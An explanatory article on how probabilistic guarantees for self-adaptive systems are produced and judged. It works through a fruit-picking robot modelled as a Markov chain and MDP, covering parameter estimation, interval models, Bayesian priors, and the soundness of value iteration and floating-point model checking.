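# Probabilistic guarantees for self-adaptive systems: how to produce them and how to judge what they prove

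## What a probabilistic guarantee for a self-adaptive system says

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its environment while it runs, and changes its own configuration to keep meeting its requirements. For example, a cloud platform can measure the load from its clients and add or remove capacity to match. Some robots and sensor networks work the same way. Engineers can foresee only some of the conditions these systems will face in operation, so they seldom claim that a requirement will always hold. Instead, they offer a probabilistic guarantee, which is a statement that the system meets the requirement with at least a given probability.

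Many of these guarantees come from probabilistic model checking, which uses a whole model of the system to compute the probability that a stated property holds. The field began in the 1980s with algorithms for checking randomised programs, and researchers have since applied it to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and mobile robots (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). The result is often a single number, such as 0.911, which means very little until the reader knows which event it describes, in which model, and where the model's own numbers came from.

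### The adaptation loop

The best-known design for a self-adaptive system comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003). It splits the system into a managed element, which does the ordinary work, and an adaptation manager, which decides when and how to reconfigure the managed element. The manager runs a loop of four activities (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) over a shared store of knowledge, so the loop is usually called MAPE-K.

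*ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) gives the example of a wireless sensor network. The manager monitors radio interference. It analyses the readings by updating a model of the network and estimating the packet loss under each available configuration. Then it plans the change to the best configuration and executes it. The knowledge store holds the model, the readings and the goals.

Engineers can prove some properties of this loop once, before it runs, such as that the executor eventually carries out every plan the planner composes. Weyns and Iftikhar check properties like this at design time and then run the checked models directly, so the results still hold in operation as long as the software that runs the models follows the rules of the modelling language.

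Packet loss, by contrast, depends on interference that nobody has measured yet, in a building whose occupants may move the furniture. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, list fifteen sources of such uncertainty. One of them, model drift, is specific to adaptation and occurs when the system changes its own structure but the model still describes the old one. They conclude that engineers should gather evidence offline for the parts that uncertainty hardly affects, and keep producing evidence for the rest at run time throughout the system's life. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) likewise warns that a static safety argument can become obsolete as operating conditions change.

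When this happens, the old proof is still valid for its model, but the model no longer resembles the system. This is arguably worse than a visible error, because rereading the proof will never expose the problem.

### A fruit-picking robot as a Markov chain

*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) describes a robot that picks fruit. The robot first tries to position itself beside a fruit. This succeeds with probability *a*; if it fails, the attempt ends. Once in position, the robot tries to pick the fruit, and the pick fails with probability *f*. After a failed pick, the robot either returns to positioning, with probability *r*, or gives up on that fruit.

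This is a Markov chain. Formally, a discrete-time Markov chain consists of

- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state;
- for every pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second in one step, such that the probabilities out of each state add up to 1;
- labels, such as "success", that mark the states of interest.

In the model, the next step depends only on the present state, so a robot on its fourth try at a fruit has the same prospects as one on its first.

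That restriction makes the arithmetic short. Write *x* for the probability that the robot eventually gets the fruit, starting from the positioning state. It can succeed straight away, with probability *a*(1 − *f*). Or it can position itself, fail the pick and retry, with probability *afr*, and then it is back where it started with probability *x* of success. So

x = a(1 − f) + afr·x

and solving for *x* gives

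**P(success) = a(1 − f) / (1 − afr).**

Gerasimou and Zhao obtain the same expression for the case *a* = 0.9. They treat the robot's probability of retrying as fixed. Suppose instead that an adaptation manager sets *r*, and that the grower requires a success probability of at least 0.90. With *a* = 0.95, *f* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.8, the success probability is 0.8075/0.886 ≈ 0.911, so the robot narrowly meets the requirement.

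If a windy week raises the pick-failure probability from 0.15 to 0.20, the probability of success drops to 0.896, below the requirement. Raising *r* to 0.9 brings it back to 0.917, and an adaptation manager is there to make this kind of correction. The manager could have the robot retry every time, but retries take time and energy. The expected time per fruit is 3.33 units if the robot never retries and 3.88 if it always does, with *f* back at 0.15 and the mean durations that Gerasimou and Zhao use (1 unit for positioning, 2 for picking, 3 for deciding).

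### Reading a probabilistic property

Engineers write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The most common one for Markov chains is PCTL, and the robot's requirement in it looks like this:

`P>=0.90 [ F "success" ]`

*The P operator*, a page in the manual for PRISM, one of the main probabilistic model checkers, explains the notation. The part in square brackets is a condition that each run of the system either satisfies or does not. `F` means "eventually", `G` means "always", and `U` means "until". The `P` in front compares the total probability of the runs that satisfy the condition with the bound. So the line means that the probability that the robot eventually reaches a success state is at least 0.90. PRISM checks this for the initial state and returns true or false. If a question mark replaces the bound, as in `P=? [ F "success"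 ]`, PRISM returns the probability itself, here 0.911.

"Eventually" in the condition above sets no deadline, so a run counts as a success however long the robot takes to get the apple. Adding a bound, as in `F<=5`, counts only runs that succeed within five steps. In Gerasimou and Zhao's chain, a first-try success takes two steps, and each retry adds three. For *r* = 0.8, the success probability is 0.8075 within two steps, 0.8996 within five and 0.9100 within eight. The robot therefore meets the 0.90 requirement with no deadline but narrowly misses it with a deadline of five steps. Steps in such a chain are transitions, so five steps need not correspond to any particular number of seconds.

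### Leaving the choice open

In the chain above, somebody has already chosen *r*. A Markov decision process (MDP) leaves that choice open. It is like a Markov chain, except that some states have a choice of actions, and each action has its own probabilities for what comes next. For the robot, the state after a failed pick has two actions, retry and abandon.

A rule for making the choices is called a strategy or policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines it as a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. Once a strategy is fixed, only chance remains, so probabilities make sense again. Setting *r* = 0.8 is a randomised strategy that depends only on the present state. "Retry once, then give up" is a strategy that needs memory, because the robot must remember whether it has already retried.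 It gives a probability of 0.923 and never takes more than five steps to succeed.

On an MDP, the same formula, `P>=0.90 [ F "success" ]`, makes a stronger claim, that the bound holds under every possible strategy. This is false for the robot, because always abandoning after a failed pick gives a success probability of only 0.8075. The best strategy, retrying every time, gives 0.942. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore distinguish verification from synthesis. Verification checks whether the property holds whatever choices are made, which is appropriate when an adversary or software nobody controls makes them, while synthesis looks for one strategy under which the property holds. An adaptation manager mostly needs synthesis, and a reader who mistakes a synthesis result for a verification result will think the system is far more robust than it is.

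### Chance and ignorance

So far we have assumed that *f* = 0.15. The outcome of the next pick can be uncertain for two different reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the world, which means that even someone who knew *f* exactly could not say whether the gripper will slip this time. The other is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about a probability, which arises here because nobody knows *f* exactly.

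Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a car. Each time the same force is applied to the accelerator, the car reaches a slightly different speed, and no realistic amount of study removes that variation. But if the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, they can remove that uncertainty by weighing it more accurately. Badings and colleagues argue that, without information on which weights are more likely, there is no logical reason to put a probability on the weight.

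An ordinary Markov chain or Markov decision process (MDP) models randomness but not ignorance of the probabilities themselves. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) points out that MDPs rest on the restrictive assumption that transition probabilities are precisely known. It surveys methods that replace each exact distribution with a set of possible ones and compute the worst case over that set. In the simplest version, each probability becomes an interval.

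If the engineers will commit only to *a* between 0.93 and 0.97 and *f* between 0.12 and 0.18, then with *r* = 0.8 the success probability lies anywhere from 0.881 to 0.941. The system could therefore fail the requirement, which the single figure of 0.911 did not show. If the manager always retries, the worst case rises to 0.916, and the requirement holds for every pair of values in the two ranges. In PRISM, the query `Pmaxmin=?` looks for the strategy with the best worst case.

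A bound computed from intervals can be too pessimistic. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines the interval model with an independent interval for each transition probability, which leaves out any relationship between the probabilities. In an orchard, dim light might spoil both positioning and picking, or the values might offset each other. If they offset each other, the computed worst case never occurs.

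A more serious problem is that using wider ranges for the numbers doesn't correct a model with the wrong structure. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues keep uncertainty about input parameters separate from uncertainty about model structure. If one fruit in ten hangs behind a branch, where nine picks in ten fail, and only one pick in fifteen fails for all the other fruit, the failure probability averaged over first picks is still exactly 0.15, so no amount of data about first picks would reveal that the model is wrong. But the robot spends its retries largely on the hidden fruit, where retrying seldom helps, and the true success probability at *r* = 0.8 is 0.871. The chain gave 0.911 because it assumes that a failed pick doesn't change the probability that the next one fails.

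*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) adopts software engineer Danny Weyns's definition of uncertainty as any departure from deterministic knowledge that may lower confidence in adaptation decisions. By this definition, uncertainty in a self-adaptive system can affect the manager's own choice of *r* as well as the engineers' report about it. A manager working from a wrong *f* may save energy by retrying less when it should retry more.

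### The parts of a guarantee

Six things have to be on the table before anyone can judge a guarantee. For the robot they are these:

| Part | What it fixes | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The event in question | The robot gets the fruit |
| Threshold | How probable the event must be | At least 0.90 |
| Time horizon | How long the system has | No limit (0.911); five steps would give 0.8996 |
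| Model | The object of the calculation | The chain with *a* = 0.95, *f* = 0.15, *r* = 0.8 |
| Assumptions | What ties the model to the world | *a* and *f* match this orchard; retries are independent; the manager really applies *r* = 0.8 |
| Confidence | How reliable the procedure behind any estimates is | None stated, because *a* and *f* are stipulated |

People usually quote a guarantee's property and threshold, but its assumptions most often go wrong. Weyns and Iftikhar are unusually frank about theirs. They state that their guarantees hold for the models, that a choice of configuration is only as good as the models behind it, and that engineers also need to test or simulate the actual system.

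Readers can easily confuse confidence with the threshold, since both are probabilities and often have values like 0.9 or 0.95. Suppose the grower ignores the model, watches 1,000 independent attempts and counts 911 successes. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the success probability runs from 0.893 to 0.929. The 0.911 estimates how often the robot gets the fruit, while the 95% describes the grower's method. If many growers each watched their own 1,000 attempts and calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, though any particular interval either contains it or doesn't. Strictly, a 95% confidence level means that at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true value, which this common approximation only comes close to achieving.

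A better gripper raises the success probability but doesn't change the 95% confidence level. Watching 4,000 attempts instead of 1,000, with the same share of successes, changes neither the estimated probability nor the confidence level, but it narrows the interval to between 0.902 and 0.920. The grower has then shown, at 95% confidence, that the robot's success probability exceeds 0.90. The first 1,000 attempts weren't enough to show this, even though the estimate was already 0.911.

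### Proof and statistical assurance

In this field, a proof is a derivation that a property holds of a model under stated assumptions. The property may itself be a bound on a probability, so a probabilistic guarantee can be proved, though people sometimes take "probabilistic" to mean "not really proved". For the robot, the algebra above proves that success in this chain has a probability of 0.911, to three decimals. The derivation uses no sampling, so its conclusion has no error rate. The 0.911 expresses uncertainty about whether the robot succeeds, not about whether the result is correct.

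Statistical assurance is a conclusion drawn from samples. It may be wrong with a stated probability, and that probability is correct only if the sampling assumptions hold. The grower's interval is an example. If all 4,000 attempts took place on one sunny afternoon in one row of trees, the interval's 95% does not apply to the orchard in October.

A computer can produce either a proof or statistical assurance. A tool that calculates over the whole model can deliver a proof, provided the tool is correct. Statistical model checking runs many random simulations of the model and reports, say, a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, which is statistical assurance about the model. The result can be wrong because the simulations happened to be unrepresentative of the model or, separately, because the model is unrepresentative of the system.

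A proof also covers only the model it is about. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2025 overview describes McIver and Morgan's study of a randomised algorithm that lets a network recover from a faulty state. In 2005 the two conjectured which starting configurations take longest on average to recover, and supported the conjecture with probabilistic model checking. Each check settled the question only for the network being checked, and proving the general conjecture took more than ten further years.

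In practice, most guarantees for self-adaptive systems combine the two. Suppose field data give 95% confidence that *a* and *f* are both inside the intervals given earlier. A proof then shows that, for every pair of values in those intervals, a robot that always retries succeeds with probability at least 0.916. Together, the data and the proof give 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.916. The guarantee also assumes that retries are independent. Neither the data nor the proof establishes this, and one hidden fruit in ten would be enough to make it false.

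## Stating the requirement and estimating the model from data

The grower's requirement of 0.90 applies to one fruit at a time. If the robot picks each fruit with probability 0.911 and the attempts are independent, it clears a tree of ten fruits with probability only 0.395. A requirement therefore has to specify whether its probability applies to one task or to a longer period.

*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds of requirement for one system, a service that monitors chronically ill patients at home and can raise an alarm. The probability that the alarm ever fails during the system's lifetime must stay below 0.26. The probability that a call to the medical analysis service leads to an alarm failure must stay below 0.0003. The second limit is almost 900 times smaller but not necessarily stricter, because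 it applies to each call and a lifetime contains a great many calls.

A requirement can also apply to the average environment or to each environment separately. Suppose nine-tenths of the fruit hang in sheltered rows, where the robot fails 12% of its picks, and the rest hang in windy rows, where it fails 42%. Averaged over first picks, *f* is still 0.15. With *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, the success probability is 0.920 in the sheltered rows and 0.809 in the windy ones, which averages to 0.909. The robot therefore meets a requirement of 0.90 on average but falls nine percentage points short in the windy rows. If the grower requires 0.90 in every row, the adaptation manager must raise *r* to at least 0.972 in the windy rows, a change that the average requirement does not call for.

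A worst case covers only the environments someone thought to list. In *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Solano, Caldas and colleagues (2019) write that list into the requirements. Their example is body-worn sensors that watch for medical emergencies. Any combination of working sensors counts as monitoring the patient, but some combinations do it better than others, so the engineers make each monitoring task conditional on its sensor being available. They leave the reliability, cost and frequency of each task as unknowns in a formula, and the running system fills these in from its own measurements.

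Requirements on quantities such as time usually concern an expected value. In PRISM, `R{"time"}<=3.8 [ F "done" ]` means that the expected time per fruit is at most 3.8 units. The robot meets this requirement at *r* = 0.8, where the expected time is 3.76 units, but not if it always retries, where it is 3.88. Limiting the expected time does not limit how long an individual fruit can take. A robot that always retries fails at least three picks on about one fruit in 350, and each of those fruits takes at least 18 units.

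### From counts to ranges

To check any of these requirements, the grower needs values for *a* and *f*. The obvious estimate is the observed share. If 950 of 1,000 positioning attempts succeed and 150 of 1,000 picks fail, the estimates are 0.95 and 0.15, the figures used so far. The true values will differ somewhat, and the Okamoto bound limits by how much. For *k* independent trials with the same success probability, the chance that the observed share misses that probability by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*k*ε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability *d* and solving for ε gives the half-width of the range:

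**ε = √( ln(2/d) / (2k) )**

Many papers call this Hoeffding's inequality, which is a more general result about bounded quantities. The bound holds for every true probability and every number of trials, so the resulting interval is sound, but it can be very wide. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a possibly loaded die that is thrown five times and never shows a particular face. At *d* = 0.1, the interval for that face's probability still extends up to 0.55.

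Halving the width of a range takes four times as many trials. Raising confidence takes far fewer extra trials, because their number depends on *d* only through a logarithm. Cutting *d* from 0.025 to 0.0025 takes only about 53% more trials for the same width. This helps with large models, where every range has to be right at once. The chance that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, so engineers divide the total error they will accept among the unknowns. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) divides it among all the transitions in the model.

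For the robot, setting *d* = 0.025 for each of *a* and *f* gives 95% confidence in both ranges together. Two ranges are enough because, as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, a step with two outcomes needs only one estimate. In their experiments, combining such savings with tighter intervals such as Clopper-Pearson cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

### Interval Markov chains

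An interval Markov chain uses these ranges in place of single transition probabilities. Any choice of probabilities within the ranges is admissible if the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. Analysing the chain gives the lowest and highest values of the property over all admissible choices. The robot's probability of success rises with *a* and falls with *f*, so it is lowest at the smallest *a* and the largest *f*.

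If the observed shares are 0.95 and 0.15, the results are:

| Trials of each kind | Range of *a* | Range of *f* | P(success), *r* = 0.8 | P(success), *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.903 to 0.997 | 0.103 to 0.197 | 0.846 to 0.974 | 0.882 to 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.935 to 0.965 | 0.135 to 0.165 | 0.891 to 0.932 | 0.923 to 0.960 |

With 1,000 trials of each kind, 0.90 lies inside both intervals, so the grower can't tell whether the robot meets or fails the requirement at either setting. With 10,000, the grower has verified constant retrying but still can't decide about *r* = 0.8, although any *r* above about 0.86 would pass. If the shares stayed the same, verifying constant retrying would take only about 2,000 trials of each kind. Verifying *r* = 0.8 would take about 32,000, because its true margin over the requirement is only about one percentage point.

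One complication in larger models is a probability range that starts at zero, which leaves open whether the transition exists. This doesn't matter when the property is the probability of reaching a state. For more complicated properties, such as returning to a charging station repeatedly, the answer can depend on which transitions exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that ordinary methods still work when every range either excludes zero or contains only zero. Otherwise, verification becomes a game against an opponent who can add and remove transitions.

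Many transitions may also depend on the same unknown quantity. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe a Mars rover that receives commands over unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the rover's position, in a known way, and on the channels' reliabilities, which are unknown but the same at every position. Independent ranges for each position would again allow a worst case that can never occur. Schnitzer and colleagues instead keep only the reliabilities consistent with all the ranges at once.

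One version of the rover problem has about 192,000 states. With 100,000 sampled runs and a required confidence of 99.9%, independent ranges bounded the best policy's success probability between 0 and 0.797. Tightening the ranges through the shared reliabilities narrowed the bounds to 0.488 and 0.515 with the same data. The most exact method would in theory do at least as well, but it ran out of time on this problem after two hours.

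### Starting from a prior

The Okamoto bound does not use anything the grower knew before the trials. Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown, and revises it as data come in. For a single probability *p*, engineers usually choose a Beta prior. In the form that Gerasimou and Zhao use, it has two parameters, a best guess *p*₀ and a strength *n*₀, which is the number of trials the guess counts as. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*n*₀*p*₀ − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(*n*₀(1 − *p*₀) − 1).

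After *n* trials in which the event happens *m* times, the result is another Beta distribution. Its strength is *n*₀ + *n*, and its best guess is

**(n₀p₀ + m) / (n₀ + n)**

The new estimate is a weighted average of the prior guess and the observed share of failures. If an expert guesses *f* = 0.10 with a strength of 200 picks, and the robot then fails 150 of 1,000 picks, the new estimate is 170/1,200 ≈ 0.142. The prior matters less as more data comes in.

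Before that happens, a confident but mistaken prior can hide a problem. Suppose the expert's 0.10 is wrong and *f* is really 0.20, which puts the robot below the requirement at *r* = 0.8. The calculated success probability falls below 0.90 only when the estimate of *f* passes 0.188. If failures occur at exactly the true rate, that takes about 1,460 picks with a prior strength of 200 and 73 with a strength of 10. Until then, a manager that relies on the estimate will not retry more.

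Rare events are harder still, because there may be no data to correct the prior. If one expert puts the probability of a collision at 0.01 and another at 0.0001, with equal strength, their estimates will still differ by a factor of 100 after any number of collision-free trials. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for an underwater repair robot. Experts need only say how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of a few bands. The method then finds the smallest and largest estimates that any prior consistent with those statements could give.

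This is much easier to defend than a single curve chosen for convenience. But the theorem behind it bounds only the estimates, so a true failure rate can lie outside the range if the experts chose the bands badly. Any Bayesian interval has its stated probability only relative to the prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid such intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for an arbitrary unknown system.

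### EPIK: priors from whole missions

Experts may not have a useful opinion about *f*. A grower is more likely to remember how often the robot came back with the fruit and how long it took. Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, uses observations like these to estimate the model's unknown transition probabilities. Suppose that in 200 past missions the robot succeeded 80% of the time and took 4.75 seconds on average. EPIK turns each figure into a distribution with a strength of 200, and uses the model to derive formulas for success and time in terms of the transition probabilities.

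A genetic algorithm then searches for Beta priors on those unknowns. For each candidate, it draws samples, puts them through the formulas and compares the resulting distributions with the experts'. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution is used to approximate another. The algorithm keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on every comparison. The engineers can then use these priors to calculate quantities nobody has observed, such as the robot's energy use.

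EPIK returns a set of answers because different parameters can produce the same observations. With *a* = 0.95, a success probability of 0.911 fits both *f* = 0.15 with *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.46 with *r* = 1 (always retrying). The expected times for these two answers are 3.76 and 7.5 units, so observing a second property, such as time, helps a great deal in telling them apart.

The evaluation covered seven variants of the fruit-picking robot and a currency-trading service, each with one to three unknown probabilities. Each search algorithm was run 30 times per variant. In the robot variants with a single unknown, the average estimates of properties withheld from the search came within 0.004 of the correct values. With two or three unknowns, the fit to the experts' distributions was looser, and the total divergence rose from 0.08 to about 0.27. The fit also worsened as Gerasimou and Zhao made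 the experts' statements conflict more. The two genetic algorithms did about equally well, and both clearly beat a third search method of a different kind.

However, the "correct" values in this test came from the same model that EPIK used. The experiment therefore shows that the search can recover parameters when the model and the experts are right, but not what happens in an orchard where the model is wrong. Gerasimou and Zhao acknowledge that the results are sound only if the experts' knowledge is accurate and the model's structure is correct.

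### Choosing what to test next

When a requirement is still undecided, the grower has to choose between testing the positioning and testing the picking. Alasmari and colleagues' tool, VERACITY, makes this choice in rounds. It computes a confidence interval for each requirement and stops if it can show that all of them hold or that one fails. Otherwise it divides the next round's testing budget among the components, according to

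- how sensitive the undecided properties are to each component's parameters, measured by the partial derivatives at the current estimates;
- how wide each property's interval is, and how close the required bound lies to its middle;
- what each test costs.

If a requirement looks close to failing, VERACITY concentrates on that one, because a single violation settles the whole question.

For the robot at *r* = 0.8, the success probability changes by about 1.08 per unit change in *a* and about 0.29 per unit change in *f*. If all trials cost the same, this rule gives 79% of them to positioning. Deciding the requirement with the Okamoto ranges would then take about 59,000 trials in all, a modest saving over the 64,000 needed with an even split.

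The gain was far larger for the patient-monitoring service, where VERACITY verified the three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000, against 125,000 when testing was split evenly among the components. In 33 further simulated scenarios for that service, at three confidence levels, it beat the even split in roughly 70% to 85% of cases. It sometimes did worse, and no method could avoid this entirely. For example, if a system calls service A and then service B, and one of them never works, the most efficient plan is to test only the broken one, but nobody knows in advance which one that is.

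VERACITY computes a new interval at the full confidence level after every round and stops at the first decisive result. Each round is another chance to stop on a misleading interval, so over the eleven rounds of the 55,000 run, the chance of at least one error can exceed the 5% allowed for each. Alasmari and colleagues' intervals are conservative, which may offset some of this, but a cautious engineer would also divide the allowed error among the rounds.

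### Errors that no interval covers

Neither wider ranges nor more trials can correct a model with the wrong structure. More trials make its answer more precise but not more accurate.

**Missing states.** The robot might bruise a fruit while picking it, and the chain has no state for that. Seeing no bruises in 1,000 picks is weak evidence that they can't happen, since an outcome with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives guarantees when the transitions are unknown, but its method needs a lower bound on the smallest transition probability. If no possible outcome is rarer than 0.01, the chance of missing a particular one in 1,000 trials is about 0.00004. The engineers have to supply that bound, and it doesn't help if the robot logs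 only "picked" or "not picked", because bruises would not be recorded. Solano and colleagues include an explicit placeholder in their requirements for tasks unknown at design time, but leave its analysis to future work.

**Hidden memory.** In the orchard where one fruit in ten hangs behind a branch, a failed pick makes the next failure more likely. The grower can see this in the log if attempts are numbered, since first picks fail 15% of the time and second picks 57%. If the grower pools all the picks made at *r* = 0.8, the estimate of *f* is 0.275, and the chain gives the correct success probability of 0.871. But if the manager switches to constant retrying, the same chain predicts 0.932 instead of the true 0.917. Self-adaptive systems are especially prone to this error because the manager uses data collected under one configuration to choose another.

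Data can expose some structural errors of this kind. In Schnitzer and colleagues' method, there may be no values of the shared parameters that fit all the ranges. If the model is right, this happens with probability at most δ, the total error allowed, so it is evidence against the model. Treating the ranges as independent rules out this check, because no single set of parameter values then has to fit them all.

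**Dependent trials.** The Okamoto bound requires independent trials. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses the Markov property to justify treating every recorded transition as an independent experiment, so if the system has hidden memory, the ranges become unreliable along with the model. Badings and colleagues add that these learning methods assume one fixed model behind all the data, an assumption that fails if the probabilities drift. Even in steady conditions, picks from the same tree can be dependent because they share its light and branches. In the extreme case where all 20 picks on each tree have the same outcome, 1,000 picks contain only 50 independent trials. The correct half-width at *d* = 0.025 is then 0.21, while the formula with *k* = 1,000 gives 0.047.

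## Computing the probability from the model, and checking the tool that does it

Once the grower has a model, a tool has to compute the probability from it. For the robot, a line of algebra is enough, because the chain reduces to one equation with one unknown. A model with a million states has about a million unknowns. Exact methods such as linear programming can solve for them in principle, but Haddad and Monmege (2014) observe in *Reachability in MDPs* that these methods do not seem to scale to large systems. Most tools therefore use value iteration, which approaches the answer in rounds.

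### Value iteration on the robot

Value iteration gives every state a value, which is the current estimate of the probability of success from there. The success state has the value 1 and every other state starts at 0. In each round, the tool recalculates every value from the values of the states that can come next. Write *x* for the value of positioning, *y* for picking and *z* for the state after a failed pick. With *a* = 0.95, *f* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.8, one round is

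- x ← 0.95·y
- y ← 0.85 + 0.15·z
- z ← 0.8·x

where the right-hand sides use the values from the previous round. After *k* rounds, *x* is exactly the probability of success within *k* steps. It climbs towards 0.9114, the probability with no deadline, without ever passing it. On an MDP, each round also picks the action with the highest or lowest resulting value in each state, depending on whether the user wants the maximum or the minimum probability.

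The rounds could go on forever, so tools usually stop when no value has changed by more than a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶. This works well for the robot because every retry cuts the remaining gap to about 11% of its previous size.

### Why small changes can hide a large error

Suppose instead that the robot waits under a ripe fruit. In each step, the fruit falls into the robot's basket or onto the ground, each with probability *p*, and otherwise stays on the branch. By symmetry, the robot eventually catches it with probability 0.5. If *p* is 10⁻⁷, the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. That change is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the tool stops and reports a probability of 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.5.

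Stopping when the relative change falls below one part in a million would end the computation later, but still too early, at an estimate of about 0.083. A smaller tolerance does not solve the problem either. In this chain, the gap between the estimate and the true probability at the start of a round equals the change in that round divided by 2*p*, so for any tolerance, the computation will still stop too early if *p* is small enough.

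Tools had used value iteration for years, but Haddad and Monmege pointed out in 2014 that no known stopping rule guaranteed a bound on the error. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tested existing tools on a 41-state model from Haddad and Monmege. The correct probability was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and MRMC, another model checker, returned 0. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks, so the problem also affects models that weren't built to provoke it.

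*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an even smaller example, with a correct answer of 0.75. PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is still wrong by far more than the tolerance.

Apart from rounding errors, value iteration that starts from 0 can only underestimate the probability. If it returns 0.9100 for the robot, the requirement of at least 0.90 holds. But if the requirement is an upper limit on the probability of a collision, an estimate that is too low makes the system look safer than it is.

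### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and approaches the answer from below. The other starts from 1 in every state that might still succeed, and approaches it from above. The true value always lies between the two, so the tool can stop when they are close enough. For the robot's positioning state, the values are:

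| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8075 | 0.9500 |
| 5 | 0.8996 | 0.9158 |
| 8 | 0.9100 | 0.9119 |

After five rounds the requirement of 0.90 is still undecided, because it lies between the two values. After eight rounds it is proved. After 20 rounds the values differ by less than one millionth.

Engineers could in theory skip the upper run and calculate in advance how many rounds are enough. The formula uses the smallest probability in the model and the number of steps it can take to reach a final outcome. For the robot, it gives 270 rounds for an accuracy of 10⁻⁶, although only 20 are needed. For a chain that needs 20 successful coin tosses in a row and restarts after each failure, it gives about 290 million. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes this kind of bound as exponential and notes that value iteration typically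 converges in far fewer rounds.

On an MDP, the upper values can get stuck above the true probabilities. Suppose the adaptation manager can also make the robot wait after a failed pick. Then *z* starts at 1 in the upper run and stays there, because waiting leads back to the same state. The upper value of *x* stays at 0.95, although the best strategy succeeds with probability 0.942. The gap can be much larger in other models. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the upper bound often stays at 1, where it is useless.

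The cause is what the field calls an end component, a set of states in which some strategy can remain forever. Haddad and Monmege remove these before the iteration starts:

- For a maximum probability, the tool merges each end component into one state and keeps only the actions that leave it. If no action leaves, the merged state counts as failure, unless it is the goal itself. For the robot, this simply deletes the option of waiting.
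- For a minimum probability, the tool counts every end component outside the goal as failure, because a strategy that stays there never reaches the goal.

This step looks only at which transitions exist, so it needs no arithmetic with probabilities.

Expected times and costs raise another difficulty because they have no natural upper limit, such as 1 for probabilities. Baier and colleagues compute a safe starting value by bounding the expected number of visits to each state. In a crude version for the robot, each visit to positioning ends the attempt with probability at least 0.05, so the expected number of visits is at most 20. Each visit leads to at most 6 units of work before the next one, so the expected time is at most 120 units. The true figure is 3.76, but the upper run only needs a starting value at least that high.

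Interval iteration can be slow. In Quatmann and Katoen's example with the answer 0.75, it took about 300,000 rounds. Their method, sound value iteration, tracks two quantities for each state: the probability of having succeeded within *k* steps and the probability of still being undecided. It then bounds the share of undecided runs that will eventually succeed, using the states with the highest and lowest shares of success among the runs already decided. For the robot, five rounds give bounds of 0.9110 and 0.9152, enough to prove the requirement. On a large set of benchmarks, Quatmann and Katoen report an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration.

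### Errors from rounding

All of this assumes that the computer adds and multiplies exactly. Most tools use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds every result to the nearest number it can store. In the usual 64-bit format, numbers near 0.5 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart.

Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, shows that rounding can make a model checker return the wrong answer on a chain of five states. The true probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, and the property requires at most 1/2, so the correct answer is "false". Floating-point arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 0.5. PRISM 4.7 in its default setting returned "true". Storm 1.6.4 was right only in exact arithmetic, and its option for sound algorithms did not help. Later releases may behave differently, but the chain is small enough for users to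 test on their own release.

A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is too small to matter in fruit picking, but Hartmanns notes that longer chains of attempts and retries produce the same effect with much less extreme probabilities, and that rounding errors can build up over many rounds. In a 2020 competition, a third model checker, mcsta, ran value iteration until the stored values stopped changing at all. Its results were still off by more than the required tolerance in 9 of the 44 problems it attempted this way.

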